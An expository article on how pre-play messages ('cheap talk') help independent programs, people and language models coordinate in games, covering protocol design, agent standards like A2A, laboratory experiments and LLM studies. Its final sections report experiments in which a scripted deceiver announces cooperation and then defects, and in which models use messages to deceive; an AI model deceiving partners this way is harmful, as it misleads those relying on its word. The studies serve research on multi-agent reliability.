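7. **Act or fall back.** If every expected message has arrived and every check has succeeded, the program plays its part of the selected outcome. Otherwise, it plays the action that does best against an opponent who is equally likely to take any action.

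In the matching game, the list contains mutual cooperation, which gives each program 3, and mutual defection, which gives each 2. Both programs keep mutual cooperation, confirm it and get 3. The protocol doesn't need to do much in this game, because the fallback action is also to cooperate.

In a harder case with three actions, two companies must send trucks to the same place to exchange goods, and they can use the north dock, the south dock or a depot.

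| Dock game | Player 2: north | Player 2: south | Player 2: depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: north | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1: south | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1: depot | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Meeting at either dock is an equilibrium that gives each program 5. If both programs pick a dock by tossing a coin, they meet half the time and average 2.5, which is less than the 3 they would get by both going to the depot. Under the protocol, both keep the two dock equilibria, choose north because it comes before south in the alphabet, confirm the choice and get 5. If something goes wrong, they fall back to the depot, which yields an average of 7/3 against a random opponent, compared with 5/3 for either dock.

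### Why follow it if nothing binds

Suppose the network loses no messages and the other company's program follows the protocol. A program that also follows it gets 3 in the matching game and 5 in the dock game. These are the highest payoffs in the two tables, so no other program could do better. The same is true of Aumann's game, where two programs that follow the protocol each get 9, and of every other common-interest game.

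In other games, a designer has to use the payoff table to work out whether following the protocol is an equilibrium. Once the programs have confirmed an outcome, neither can gain by changing only its own action, because the outcome is itself an equilibrium. But a program might gain by deliberately making a check fail and then playing the best reply to the other's fallback action. Following the protocol is an equilibrium only if doing this gives the program no higher payoff than the selected outcome.

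Following the protocol is never the only equilibrium. If the other truck goes to the depot whatever messages arrive, the best reply is to go there too. The protocol also doesn't answer Aumann's objection, since a program can send all the right messages in his game and then defect. Designers therefore have reason to follow the protocol in that game only if they believe that more than seven in eight of the programs that pass its checks will keep to it. A contract or an inspection of the code might justify that belief, but then the companies would be relying on something other than cheap talk. This problem does not arise in the dock game, because a program that will go to the depot gets 3 if the other truck goes there too and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by announcing a dock.

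The next table shows what can happen if the designers leave out one part of the protocol and keep the rest.

| Part left out | Example of a failure | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Dock game: the partner uses a protocol in which repeating "north" only acknowledges a suggestion, and it drives to the depot | 0 and 2 |
| Common action names | Dock game: one company's "north" is the other's "south", and both programs confirm "north" | 0 each |
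| Selection rule | Aumann's game: one program uses payoff dominance and the other risk dominance, so confirmation fails and both fall back | 7 each instead of 9 |
| Tie-breaking | Dock game: each program picks a dock by tossing a coin, and both fall back when they disagree | 4 each on average instead of 5 |
| Confirmation | Dock game: a bug makes one program sort the names backwards, and nobody notices | 0 each instead of 3 |
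| Stopping point | Dock game: each program waits for a reply to its latest message | The trucks never leave |
| Fallback | Dock game: after a failed check, one program tries the north dock and the other the depot | 0 and 2 instead of 3 each |

The swapped names are the hardest error to detect. Exchanging north and south leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the two tables and the confirmations match, but the trucks still miss each other. Only a link between the names and the actual docks can prevent this. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba (2013) gives the famous engineering example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which failed because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

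Comparing the payoffs matters less than comparing the names. If two programs have different payoff tables but confirm the same outcome, each has found it to be an equilibrium using its own figures. Comparing payoffs can still help catch errors in those figures, and Clifton warns that agents may model the same encounter as different games.

### When the last message may get lost

Confirmation is harder if the network sometimes loses messages. In the dock game, if player 2's final reply is lost, player 2 drives to the north dock, but player 1 hears nothing and falls back to the depot. Player 1 could acknowledge the reply, but that acknowledgement could also be lost, as could any further acknowledgement.

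Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that a long series of acknowledgements can fail to solve this problem. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only player 1 learns which. In the ordinary game, which is more likely, both should take a safe action. In the special game, both get 10 if they take a risky action together, but a player who takes it alone loses 20, and the safe action yields 0. When the special game arises, player 1's computer automatically notifies player 2's. The computers then acknowledge each other's messages until the network loses one. (The payoffs here are only an illustration, as is the loss rate of 1 per cent below.)

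1. If player 2 receives nothing, the ordinary game is much more likely, so player 2 takes the safe action.
2. Suppose player 1's computer has sent the notice and received no reply. The network lost either the notice or the reply, and the notice is slightly the likelier of the two, at 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.25 per cent. If it lost the notice, player 2 takes the safe action. The risky action is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5, and player 1 takes the safe action too.
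3. Player 2, after receiving the notice and replying, is in the same position with respect to the reply. The argument repeats for every later message.

The players therefore take the safe action even after a hundred acknowledgements, when each knows that the other knows, many times over, that the special game has arisen. *Faulty Communication* finds that this still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

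The argument works because, at each step, a player thinks the probability that the other has received the last message is slightly below 1/2, while the risky action requires a probability of at least 2/3. If the threshold were 2/5, as it is in the matching game, players could coordinate on the risky action as long as the network lost fewer than a third of messages.

A fixed last message makes coordination possible in riskier games too. Suppose two programs use the illustrative protocol for Aumann's game, and the network loses each message with probability 1 per cent. After sending the final reply, player 2 is 99 per cent sure that it will arrive, which is above the threshold of 7/8, so player 2 should cooperate. If the reply arrives, player 1 knows that player 2 will cooperate. If no reply arrives, player 1 thinks there is slightly less than an even chance that player 2 sent a reply, and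 should defect.

Both programs then cooperate in 96.1 per cent of games, both defect in 3.0 per cent, and player 2 cooperates alone in 1.0 per cent (the figures are rounded). The expected payoffs are about 8.93 for player 1 and 8.85 for player 2. Player 2 could reduce the risk further by sending three copies of the final reply. But if the network lost more than one message in eight and player 2 sent only one copy, cooperating would no longer be worthwhile for player 2.

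*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who tells both players which game they are in. A player who hears from the mediator knows that the other probably has too, and both can take the risky action if messages fail rarely enough given the payoffs. The article concludes that theorists should pay more attention to the communication protocol and less to how many layers of knowledge the players have.

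A trusted mediator could also tell the players what to do. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that players can replace any such mediator with talk among themselves if there are more than three times as many players as in the largest group that might deviate together. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, there must be more than four times as many. Even with a single deviator, the theorem therefore covers only games with at least four players, or five if messages can be delayed, so it gives no general guarantee for two programs. The illustrative protocol does not need that guarantee, because both programs can work out the selected outcome from the payoff table.

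### Programs with no common language

The protocol assumes that both programs can read its messages. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), the computer scientists Juba and Sudan asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate without any common language or background. They were motivated partly by the growing burden of setting up common protocols between computers. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), they argued that such communication is feasible if the parties have compatible goals and can verify whether they have achieved those goals.

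Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Brief Announcement*, describe a model with a user, a server whose help the user wants, and the rest of the world. A referee decides from the state of the world whether the user has reached its goal. For example, a user who wants a printed document needs to get the printer to produce it, but doesn't need to understand the printer's commands beyond that.

The main requirement is feedback, called sensing. The user needs a signal, based on what it can observe, that is positive only when it has reached the goal. Some strategy for dealing with the server must also turn the signal positive. The user can then run all possible strategies side by side until one succeeds. Juba adds that, for goals with a definite end, no user can work with every server in a given set without this kind of feedback.

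The search can be extremely slow. Juba imagines servers that ignore a user until it sends a particular password, or "magic string". If the string has 30 binary digits, the user might have to try more than a billion possibilities. The search is much faster if the user roughly resembles the kinds of user the server's designer expected. Juba sees reason to pursue such methods even though they can be slow, because standards committees can foresee only a limited range of uses.

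A single game lacks the feedback that this theory requires. The programs learn whether they have coordinated only when they receive their payoffs, and by then neither can try another action. Goldreich and colleagues restrict their model to forgiving goals, which a user can still achieve after any finite series of mistakes. In a single game, a truck that goes to the wrong dock cannot try again.

Programs could still use trial and error during the message stage to learn parts of each other's language. In the matching game, one program might ask which action yields 3 if both take it, and learn that the other program's label for it is "2". But no question about the payoffs can distinguish the north dock from the south dock.

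### How hard it is to find the best equilibrium

A protocol also needs a selection rule that both programs can carry out in time. This is easy in a common-interest game, where a program only has to find the cell with the highest payoffs. If two players have 1,000 actions each, the table has a million cells, which a computer can search in a fraction of a second. But the table grows quickly with the number of players. If thirty players have two actions each, it has more than a billion cells.

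The task is much harder in general, when the best equilibrium may require players to randomise. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite proofs that finding an optimal Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard, so a fast method for all such games would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows such a method. Finding any Nash equilibrium, optimal or not, is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists also believe to be hard, though less so.

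Equilibria with talk can also be hard to compute. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, study games in which a sender has private information and a receiver acts on the sender's message. Finding one equilibrium is trivial, because babbling is always an equilibrium. But finding the equilibrium that is best for the sender, or best for the two together, is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain fixed margin of it. Even deciding whether the receiver can do better than under babbling is NP-hard. Finding the sender's best equilibrium is easy when the receiver has only two actions or the number of possible states of the world is fixed.

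These results matter to designers because two programs that both search for the best equilibrium may run out of time and settle on different ones. A protocol can prevent this by prescribing the search method in detail, or by having one program propose an equilibrium and the other check it. Checking is much easier than searching. In the game with 1,000 actions each, if the proposal gives each player a definite action, the second program needs to check only 999 alternatives per player, or 1,998 in total. It can confirm that neither player would gain by deviating, but it cannot always tell whether a better equilibrium exists.

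### Preparing actions before a deadline

Designers could also replace the announcements with prepared actions. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, analyse games in which each player prepares an action and can change it at random moments before a deadline. The players can see each other's prepared actions, and the last ones take effect at the deadline. Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext work roughly this way before they open. For half an hour, traders can post, change and withdraw orders that everyone can see, and the orders still posted at the opening are binding.

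In every two-player common-interest game, if the players have enough time, they almost certainly reach the efficient outcome in every equilibrium of the preparation game. The proof has two steps:

1. Once both players have prepared the best outcome, neither wants to change. A player who did so might not get another chance before the deadline, and would then receive less.
2. If player 1 prepares its part of the best outcome, player 2 will therefore prepare the other part at the next opportunity. So player 1 can get close to the highest payoff simply by preparing that action and waiting.

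For example, suppose both players of Aumann's game start with "defect" prepared, and each gets a chance to change once a second on average. With ten seconds left, player 1 can decide to prepare "cooperate" at its first chance. The probability that player 1 gets a chance and player 2 then gets one before the deadline is about 99.95 per cent. Player 1 can therefore expect at least 8.995, and since every other outcome yields at most 8, both players must cooperate with probability at least 99.5 per cent in any equilibrium. With two seconds left, the probability that both get their chances in that order is only 59 per cent.

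Calcagno and colleagues distinguish this from cheap talk because each prepared action has some chance of becoming final, so a player who prepares "cooperate" takes a risk that a player who only promises to cooperate does not. This risk rules out babbling and explains why the result holds even when the worse equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The result depends on how the preparation stage works. If players could not see each other's prepared actions, the stage would make no difference. If they could change them only at the same moments, they could keep preparing the worse equilibrium, since neither would gain by changing alone.

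More than two players can also get stuck on a worse outcome, because one player's change may not be enough to persuade the rest. Calcagno and colleagues prove that the efficient outcome still prevails if the players' preferences are similar enough. They measure each player's loss from missing the best outcome as a share of that player's largest possible loss, and let K be the greatest ratio between two players' shares for the same outcome. If all players get chances to change equally often, the result holds if K is below 2 for three players, below 1.5 for four and below 1.125 for ten.

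With a preparation stage, two companies' programs need no common selection rule and no reason to believe each other's promises. But the companies must agree to use a platform that displays the prepared actions and carries them out at the deadline. The displayed actions therefore determine what is played, whereas cheap-talk messages by definition do not.

### What current agent protocols cover

Developers have already agreed on several protocols for AI agents. One of the main ones is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for independent agents that cannot see each other's internal workings. Its four stated goals are to let agents discover each other's capabilities, negotiate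 whether to exchange text, files or structured data, manage joint tasks, and exchange information securely.

A2A covers much of the recognition step. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed location that other agents can look up. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists the card's contents, which include the protocol version, the agent's skills, the types of content it accepts and how other agents must identify themselves. Checking the version matters because A2A 1.0 is incompatible with older clients, as *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains. A2A also has a selection rule for connections, under which an agent takes the first interface on the other's list that it can use, and stops if it can use none.

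The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Its 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed the opening handshake between the two sides. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so each side can check compatibility at any point.

Neither protocol specifies which equilibrium agents should choose. "Negotiate" in A2A's goals refers to the format of the exchange. Two agents that fully comply with the specification could still go to different docks. They could discuss which dock to choose in English through A2A messages, but the protocol would not determine what they concluded or whether they acted on it.

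Designers could add a selection rule to A2A without replacing it, because A2A allows extensions. For example, A2UI, an extension for user interfaces, has a unique identifier that includes its version number, and agents can list it on their Agent Cards. A selection protocol could have the same kind of identifier, which would let two programs recognise that they both follow it before they exchanged any payoffs. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, an agent can also declare an extension required, and agents can verify the signatures on one another's cards. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the agent will act.

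## Do people keep to what they announce?

A protocol can settle which messages two agents exchange, but the agents may still not do what they announced. Economists have studied how people behave in this situation since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, students see a payoff table with neutrally named actions, such as A and B, and earn money according to the results. Students who are allowed to send a message can usually only complete a sentence such as "I intend to choose ...". Most experiments run for many rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

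### One speaker or two

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way and two-way messages in two kinds of game. In one, players get 1,000 each if both cooperate. A defector gets 800 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is risky because it has the higher expected payoff only if a player believes the other is more than 4/5 likely to cooperate. But a player who means to defect gains nothing by falsely promising to cooperate.

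Charness reports that over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated in none of the pairings without talk, 53 per cent of those with one speaker and 90 per cent of those with two. The ranking was different in the other kind of game, which adds a cooperative action that is not part of any equilibrium. There, one-way talk led to more efficient play, but two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures.

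The level-k model predicts that two speakers do better than one in the first game, because a cautious lone speaker announces the safe action and takes it. Charness observed this behavior when 24 students in Barcelona played that game with one speaker. The speaker announced defection, the safe action, in 20 of 120 pairings, and both players then defected in 19 of those. In the other 100 pairings, the speaker promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 86.

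But the model predicts just as many cautious announcements in games like Aumann's, where only 15 of Charness's 330 speakers announced defection. Speakers seem to consider how an announcement will affect the listener, even when they are cautious.

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared messages with a record of past conduct. Groups of 20 students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds of each game and met each opponent only once per game. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message. In others, one player saw what the other had done against someone else in the previous round. In a stag hunt where a defector always got 55, players reached one of the two equilibria in 51 per cent of pairings with neither, 67 per cent with a record and 84 per cent with a message. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate is not credible, messages and records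 each raised cooperation from 22 to 40 per cent of choices.

### Speakers who could gain by lying

Charness tested Aumann's argument that a promise to cooperate is worthless if a player who plans to defect would make it too. In each pair, a randomly chosen speaker marked an intended action on a paper form, and the experimenters delivered it to the listener before either player acted. Eighteen students played Aumann's game this way in 90 pairings. Speakers promised to cooperate in 89 of them, and both players cooperated in 77, or 86 per cent of all pairings. Without messages, both players cooperated in 17 per cent.

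Listeners were right to trust these promises, but only by a small margin. Speakers kept 79 of the 89, or 88.8 per cent, and cooperating is the better choice for a listener only if that rate is above 87.5 per cent. In the units of Aumann's table, a listener who cooperated after a promise could expect 7.99, and one who defected could expect 7.89.

To test whether the students had simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness had another group play a prisoner's dilemma with the same forms. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings and kept the promise in seven. A written promise therefore did not bind people when they could gain by breaking it no matter what the listener did.

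*When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports results more favourable to Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton had 160 students in Manchester play ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In the sessions with talk, both players announced an action at the same time. Half the students played Cooper and colleagues' game. The rest played a version in which a defector gets 900 against a cooperator and 700 against another defector. This version has the same threshold as Aumann's game.

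Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but they kept their promises more often in the first. When both players promised to cooperate, both did so in 137 of 148 cases in the first game and 32 of 130 in the second. Of the players who broke a promise, three quarters in the first game were responding to a partner who had announced defection, compared with about a quarter in the second.

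| Game and experiment | Speakers | Threshold belief | Both cooperate, without talk | Both cooperate, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defector always gets 800: Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds | One | 0.80 | 0% | 53% |
| The same | Two | 0.80 | 0% | 90% |
| The same: Clark, Kay and Sefton | Two | 0.80 | 2% | 70% |
| A defector gets 900 or 700: Clark, Kay and Sefton | Two | 0.875 | 5.5% | 18.5% |
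| The same: Charness | One | 0.875 | Not tested | 84% |
| Aumann's game: Charness | One | 0.875 | 17% | 86% |

Contrary to the strict form of Aumann's argument, talk changed behaviour in Clark, Kay and Sefton's second game, raising cooperation from 19 to 42 per cent of choices. But mismatches also rose, from 27 to 47 per cent of pairings, so the average payoff per round fell slightly, from about 649 to 638. In the first game, talk raised the average payoff from 684 to about 886.

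The payoffs alone cannot explain the difference between Manchester and Barcelona. When Charness used the payoffs of Clark, Kay and Sefton's second game, all 120 speakers promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairings. Charness suggests that any of three other differences might matter: he had one speaker instead of two, paper instead of computers, and different students. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments, Agranov finds that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs, while the effect of two-way messages varies more from study to study. This counts against Ellingsen and Östling's prediction that two speakers will usually do better in Aumann's game.

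Clark, Kay and Sefton also tested a game in which talk should have worked well. A defector gets 900 against another defector but only 700 against a cooperator, so a player who plans to defect has a reason to say so. The threshold is 3/4, lower than in their other games. Yet in the one session with talk, players promised to cooperate only about half of the time. Both players promised in 25 of 100 pairings, and both then cooperated in 18 of these. More often, players announced defection and settled for 900 each.

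Given how others behaved, announcing defection was the better choice, because mutual cooperation earned only 100 more than mutual defection. Clark, Kay and Sefton calculate that promising to cooperate would have been better if mutual defection had been worth less than about 850. So a credible promise may not be worth making, a possibility that Farrell and Rabin's two tests do not cover.

### Message first or action first

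Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that it matters whether the speaker chooses the message or the action first. The students played a slightly milder version of Aumann's game, in which a lone cooperator got 10 instead of 0. Both players cooperated in 13 per cent of pairings without talk, 88 per cent when the speaker chose the message first, and 38 per cent when the speaker secretly chose an action before writing the message.

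The order mattered even though it changes neither the payoffs nor what the listener can see. Charness's counts do not support one possible explanation, that speakers lied more readily about an action they had already taken. Across all three versions of the game, 19 of the 30 speakers who defected (63 per cent) announced cooperation when the message came first, compared with 63 of 95 (66 per cent) when the action came first.

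Speakers cooperated far more often when they sent the message before choosing their action (91 per cent) than when they chose the action first (47 per cent). Among those who had promised to cooperate, the figures were 94 and 57 per cent. In both cases, listeners could learn fairly little from the content of the message, which supports that part of Aumann's argument. But the chance to send a message first seems to have changed what speakers intended to do, which fits Farrell's account.

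The evidence on the order of message and action is weaker than the evidence on talk itself. Only six groups of six students acted before writing their messages. Two of these groups cooperated nearly all the time, two soon defected nearly all the time, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Counting each group as one observation, Charness found that they differed significantly from the groups that wrote first, but not from the groups without talk.

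### Nine players at once

A larger group gives each player more people to worry about. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had 252 students play in groups of nine that stayed together for eight rounds. In every round, each player chose a number from 1 to 7. In the groups with talk, the players first announced numbers and saw how many people had announced each one.

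In the minimum game, a player who chose e when the lowest choice in the group was m earned, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10e

Everyone gets $1.30 if all choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. If even one player chooses 1, those who chose 7 get $0.10. In the median game, the payoff depends on the group's middle choice instead, so one player who departs from a unanimous group doesn't change the others' payoffs.

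Talk helped in both games. In the median game, most players were choosing 7 by the end in two of eight groups without talk and in seven of eight with it. In the minimum game, most were choosing 7 in none of the four groups without talk and in six of the eight with it. But a majority is a lenient standard in the minimum game, because one low choice hurts everyone.

In one group that played the minimum game with talk, all nine players chose 7 in every round and earned $10.40 each, the most possible. In another, players earned $3.90 on average, less than in any of the four groups without talk. In the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and chose something lower, while others announced 1 and chose it.

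A calculation shows why a few broken promises matter so much. Suppose the eight other players have all announced 7, and anyone who breaks the promise chooses 1. Choosing 7 is then better on average than a safe $0.70 only if the chance that all eight keep their word is more than 50 per cent. If they decide independently, each must keep their word with a probability of about 92 per cent. In the first round, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 chose it. At that rate, all eight would keep their word only about 30 per cent of the time.

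### First rounds and single plays

Two programs that meet only once are in the position of players in a first round. McDaniel notes that by later rounds, people have seen how others behave, which can affect them even if they never meet the same partner twice.

In Charness's experiments, when players could not talk, both cooperated in 25 to 35 per cent of pairings in the early rounds and about 10 per cent later. When the message came before the action, the rate was high throughout and only slightly lower in the first and last rounds. Talk therefore helped from the start, but part of its advantage in the overall averages arises because cooperation declined without it.

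Players' behaviour also changed during other experiments. When only one player could speak, the share of pairings that reached the efficient outcome in Cooper and colleagues' experiment fell from 65 per cent in the first half of the session to 53 per cent in the second. In the two main games of Clark, Kay and Sefton, the share of players who promised to cooperate rose from 66 per cent in the first round to 88 per cent in the fourth, so some players apparently had to learn to make the promise.

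Results from later rounds are poor evidence about a single play, as the experiments with larger groups show most clearly. In the first round of Blume and Ortmann's median game, 54 per cent of players chose 7 with talk and 29 per cent without it. In the minimum game, about 80 per cent chose 7 whether or not they could talk. Talk helped in that game only in later rounds, as cooperation collapsed in the groups that could not talk.

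In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) measured players' beliefs and actions in eight one-shot, two-player games with one speaker. Speakers used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Messages changed beliefs and actions even in games that players could solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior actions.

This supports Ellingsen and Östling's idea that talk reassures people who doubt one another's reasoning. Equilibrium theory and a model related to level-k together explained many of the results, but neither explained the behavior of the more sophisticated speakers well.

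### When the players want different outcomes

When players prefer different equilibria, letting both speak can help less than letting only one speak. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested this in a game where both players want to match but disagree about which match is better. According to Agranov, players coordinated in 48 per cent of cases without talk, 55 per cent when both spoke once and 95 per cent when only one spoke. Farrell's theory also predicts a modest gain from one round of two-way talk.

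Messages from only one player are not always enough to achieve coordination. In Duffy and Feltovich's version of Chicken, one-way messages raised coordination only from 48 to 53 per cent. Agranov also found that talk had little effect in a stag hunt in which only one player gains from moving to the efficient outcome.

### What people bring to the laboratory

Many people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying. Of the 95 speakers in Charness's experiment who had already defected, 32 admitted it, although a successful lie would have earned them more. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found that players told the truth about their own preferences about 80 per cent of the time. A designer can build a program without this honesty, so the designers of other programs have no reason to assume it.

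People also learn more from a message than the action it names. Clark, Kay and Sefton suggest comparing "I intend to choose" with "I want you to choose". The second is not a promise, so players who care about keeping their word might respond to it differently. Agranov reports that free-form messages improved coordination in one experiment because they conveyed attitudes as well as intended actions. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, people cooperate more after free conversation than after messages that can only name an action. Two programs that exchange a "C" or a "D" are closer to people who can only name an action.

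Students in one laboratory may also share expectations about one another that students elsewhere lack. With identical payoffs, Charness's speakers in Barcelona kept 89 per cent of their promises to cooperate, just above the threshold, while players in Manchester kept only about half of theirs when both had promised. A program would have done best to cooperate after a promise in Barcelona and to defect in Manchester, but it could not have worked this out from the payoffs alone.

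## Do announcements coordinate language models?

Like students in a laboratory, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already share a language when they play a game they have never seen. An experimenter describes the game in English, asks each model for a message, shows it the other players' messages and then asks for an action. Models from different makers are similar to the hypothetical independently designed programs in earlier sections, except that they can all read and write English.

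### What models do in silence

Some models coordinate so well without messages that messages would add little. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play one-shot games against copies of themselves. Each copy was told that the other player was the same model, but the two could not communicate. They rotated the names of the actions so that a model that always picks the first option would not seem to be coordinating.

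Each result was scored on a scale from 0, the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, to 1, the best joint outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of seven kinds of two-player game, including the stag hunt. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt.

A model paired with a copy of itself can use its own choice to predict its partner's. This helps in games that reward matching actions but can hurt in games that reward different actions, where several small models scored below −0.5 (−1 is the worst possible score).

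Programs from different makers have less basis for predicting that their partners will reason as they do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in every combination. In a stag hunt without messages, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag, so messages could still improve coordination between models from different makers.

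### One word before a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four models from different makers in one group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose stag or hare. Choosing stag earned a model 10 points if all four chose it and nothing otherwise. Choosing hare always earned 3 points.

A model should therefore choose stag only if it estimates more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will. For this, if the others decide independently and are equally likely to choose stag, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to do so.

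In one version, the models chose without communicating. In the other, each first broadcast a single word, which the instructions described as non-binding cheap talk. The cooperation rate was 0 per cent without communication and 96.7 per cent with it. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent, so being related made much less difference once the models could communicate.

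Aumann's objection is weak here, because a model that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them. The safe choice also gives a fixed payoff in Cooper and colleagues' game, and two-way talk worked well there too.

The models played three rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, so these averages do not directly measure cooperation in a single play. But even if every failure in the mixed groups with talk had happened in the first round, the cooperation rate in that round would still have been about 90 per cent.

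The instructions raise a larger doubt. Before choosing its word, each model was told that its message should help it coordinate with the others for the best outcome. Models in the silent version received no such hint, so some of the improvement may come from the hint rather than the words exchanged.

Madmoun and Lahlou also report a rise from 0 to 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, but those models played a different game. Four players put tokens into a pot, and the experimenters multiplied the total by four and shared it equally among them. A player lost nothing by contributing, because each token put in returned one token to its owner.

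In a version with a multiplier of 1.6, a player got back only 0.4 of each token contributed. Players could also pay to punish one another. Talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that models which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

### First rounds and cautious models

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had the same four models play the stag hunt again, this time for five rounds. In the first round, 98 per cent of choices were stag. There were twenty groups of four, so about two choices were hare, and at least eighteen groups got the full payoff. This is the best evidence here on how models from different makers might behave in a single play, although these models knew they were in a numbered round of a longer game.

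The share of stag choices then fell to 85 per cent by the fifth round. All four models chose stag in 77 per cent of rounds overall, well below what one might expect from the earlier experiment.

The first-round result also depends on which models are in the group. When El Mir and colleagues replaced some of the original models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o chose hare from the start in 8 of 13 games in one set of groups and 4 of 14 in another. In one of these games, GPT-4o's reasoning was that everyone had announced stag, but that differences in capitalization might signal uncertainty. It had no record of past actions to rely on, so it chose hare for the safe 3 points.

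Each of these groups contained a scripted deceiver, but the deceiver's first-round message was the same as an honest one, so GPT-4o would probably have been just as cautious in an honest group. If so, a group that included GPT-4o would have failed in about four out of nine single plays, even if every other member had done what it announced.

### One deceiver

The deceiver was a short script that replaced one model and always announced stag but chose hare. The hunt needs all four players, so the group could not succeed, and the experiment is more informative about how the other models reacted.

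In the first round, the models chose stag 98 per cent of the time, and every model that did got nothing. The rate fell to 43 per cent in the second round and stayed between 27 and 43 per cent after that. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually kept returning to stag and averaged 0.45.

A model that plays only once can't use what it learns in the first round. The models believed a promise they couldn't check, much as Charness's listeners did. Breaking the promise also lowered the script's own score, to 3 in a round where honest play would almost certainly have earned 10. The script therefore represents a saboteur or a faulty program better than a selfish one. These results don't show how models would treat a promise in Aumann's game, where the deceiver profits.

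### Hiding some of the messages

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each model could see. In a ring, each model saw its two neighbours' words. In a star, one model saw every word and the other three saw only that model's word. Some groups read a description of these limits, while others received fewer messages with no sign that any were missing. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four models chose stag.

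| Which messages the models saw | With a description | Without a description |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Ring: two neighbours' messages | 5% | 100% |
| Star: three models see only the central one's message | 0% | 80% |

Missing information cannot explain the collapse in the ring, since models that saw equally few messages but were not told that any were hidden cooperated every time. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that models told about the hidden messages become unsure what the unseen players intend. A similar doubt about what the other player knows prevents cooperation in Rubinstein's email game.

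However, the two sets of instructions differed in other ways. The version with a description told the models to consider what unseen players might have said and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The version without one left out the number of players and hid the past actions of unseen players. Such details seem to matter, because the success rates in the first row of the table differ by 30 percentage points even though no messages were hidden in either version.

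Two programs that send each other messages don't have this problem, because there is no third player to be uncertain about. For larger groups, the experiment is a reason to show every message to everyone.

### Copies that play ten rounds

The largest of these experiments paired each model with a copy of itself. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, simulated 19,200 pairs, each playing ten rounds of one of four games. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the pairs, both players sent a one-sentence message before each round.

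The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Across all four games, talk reduced this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. The measure cannot be applied to a game played only once, and it counts a player that defects in every round as perfectly stable, so the joint outcomes are more relevant to equilibrium selection.

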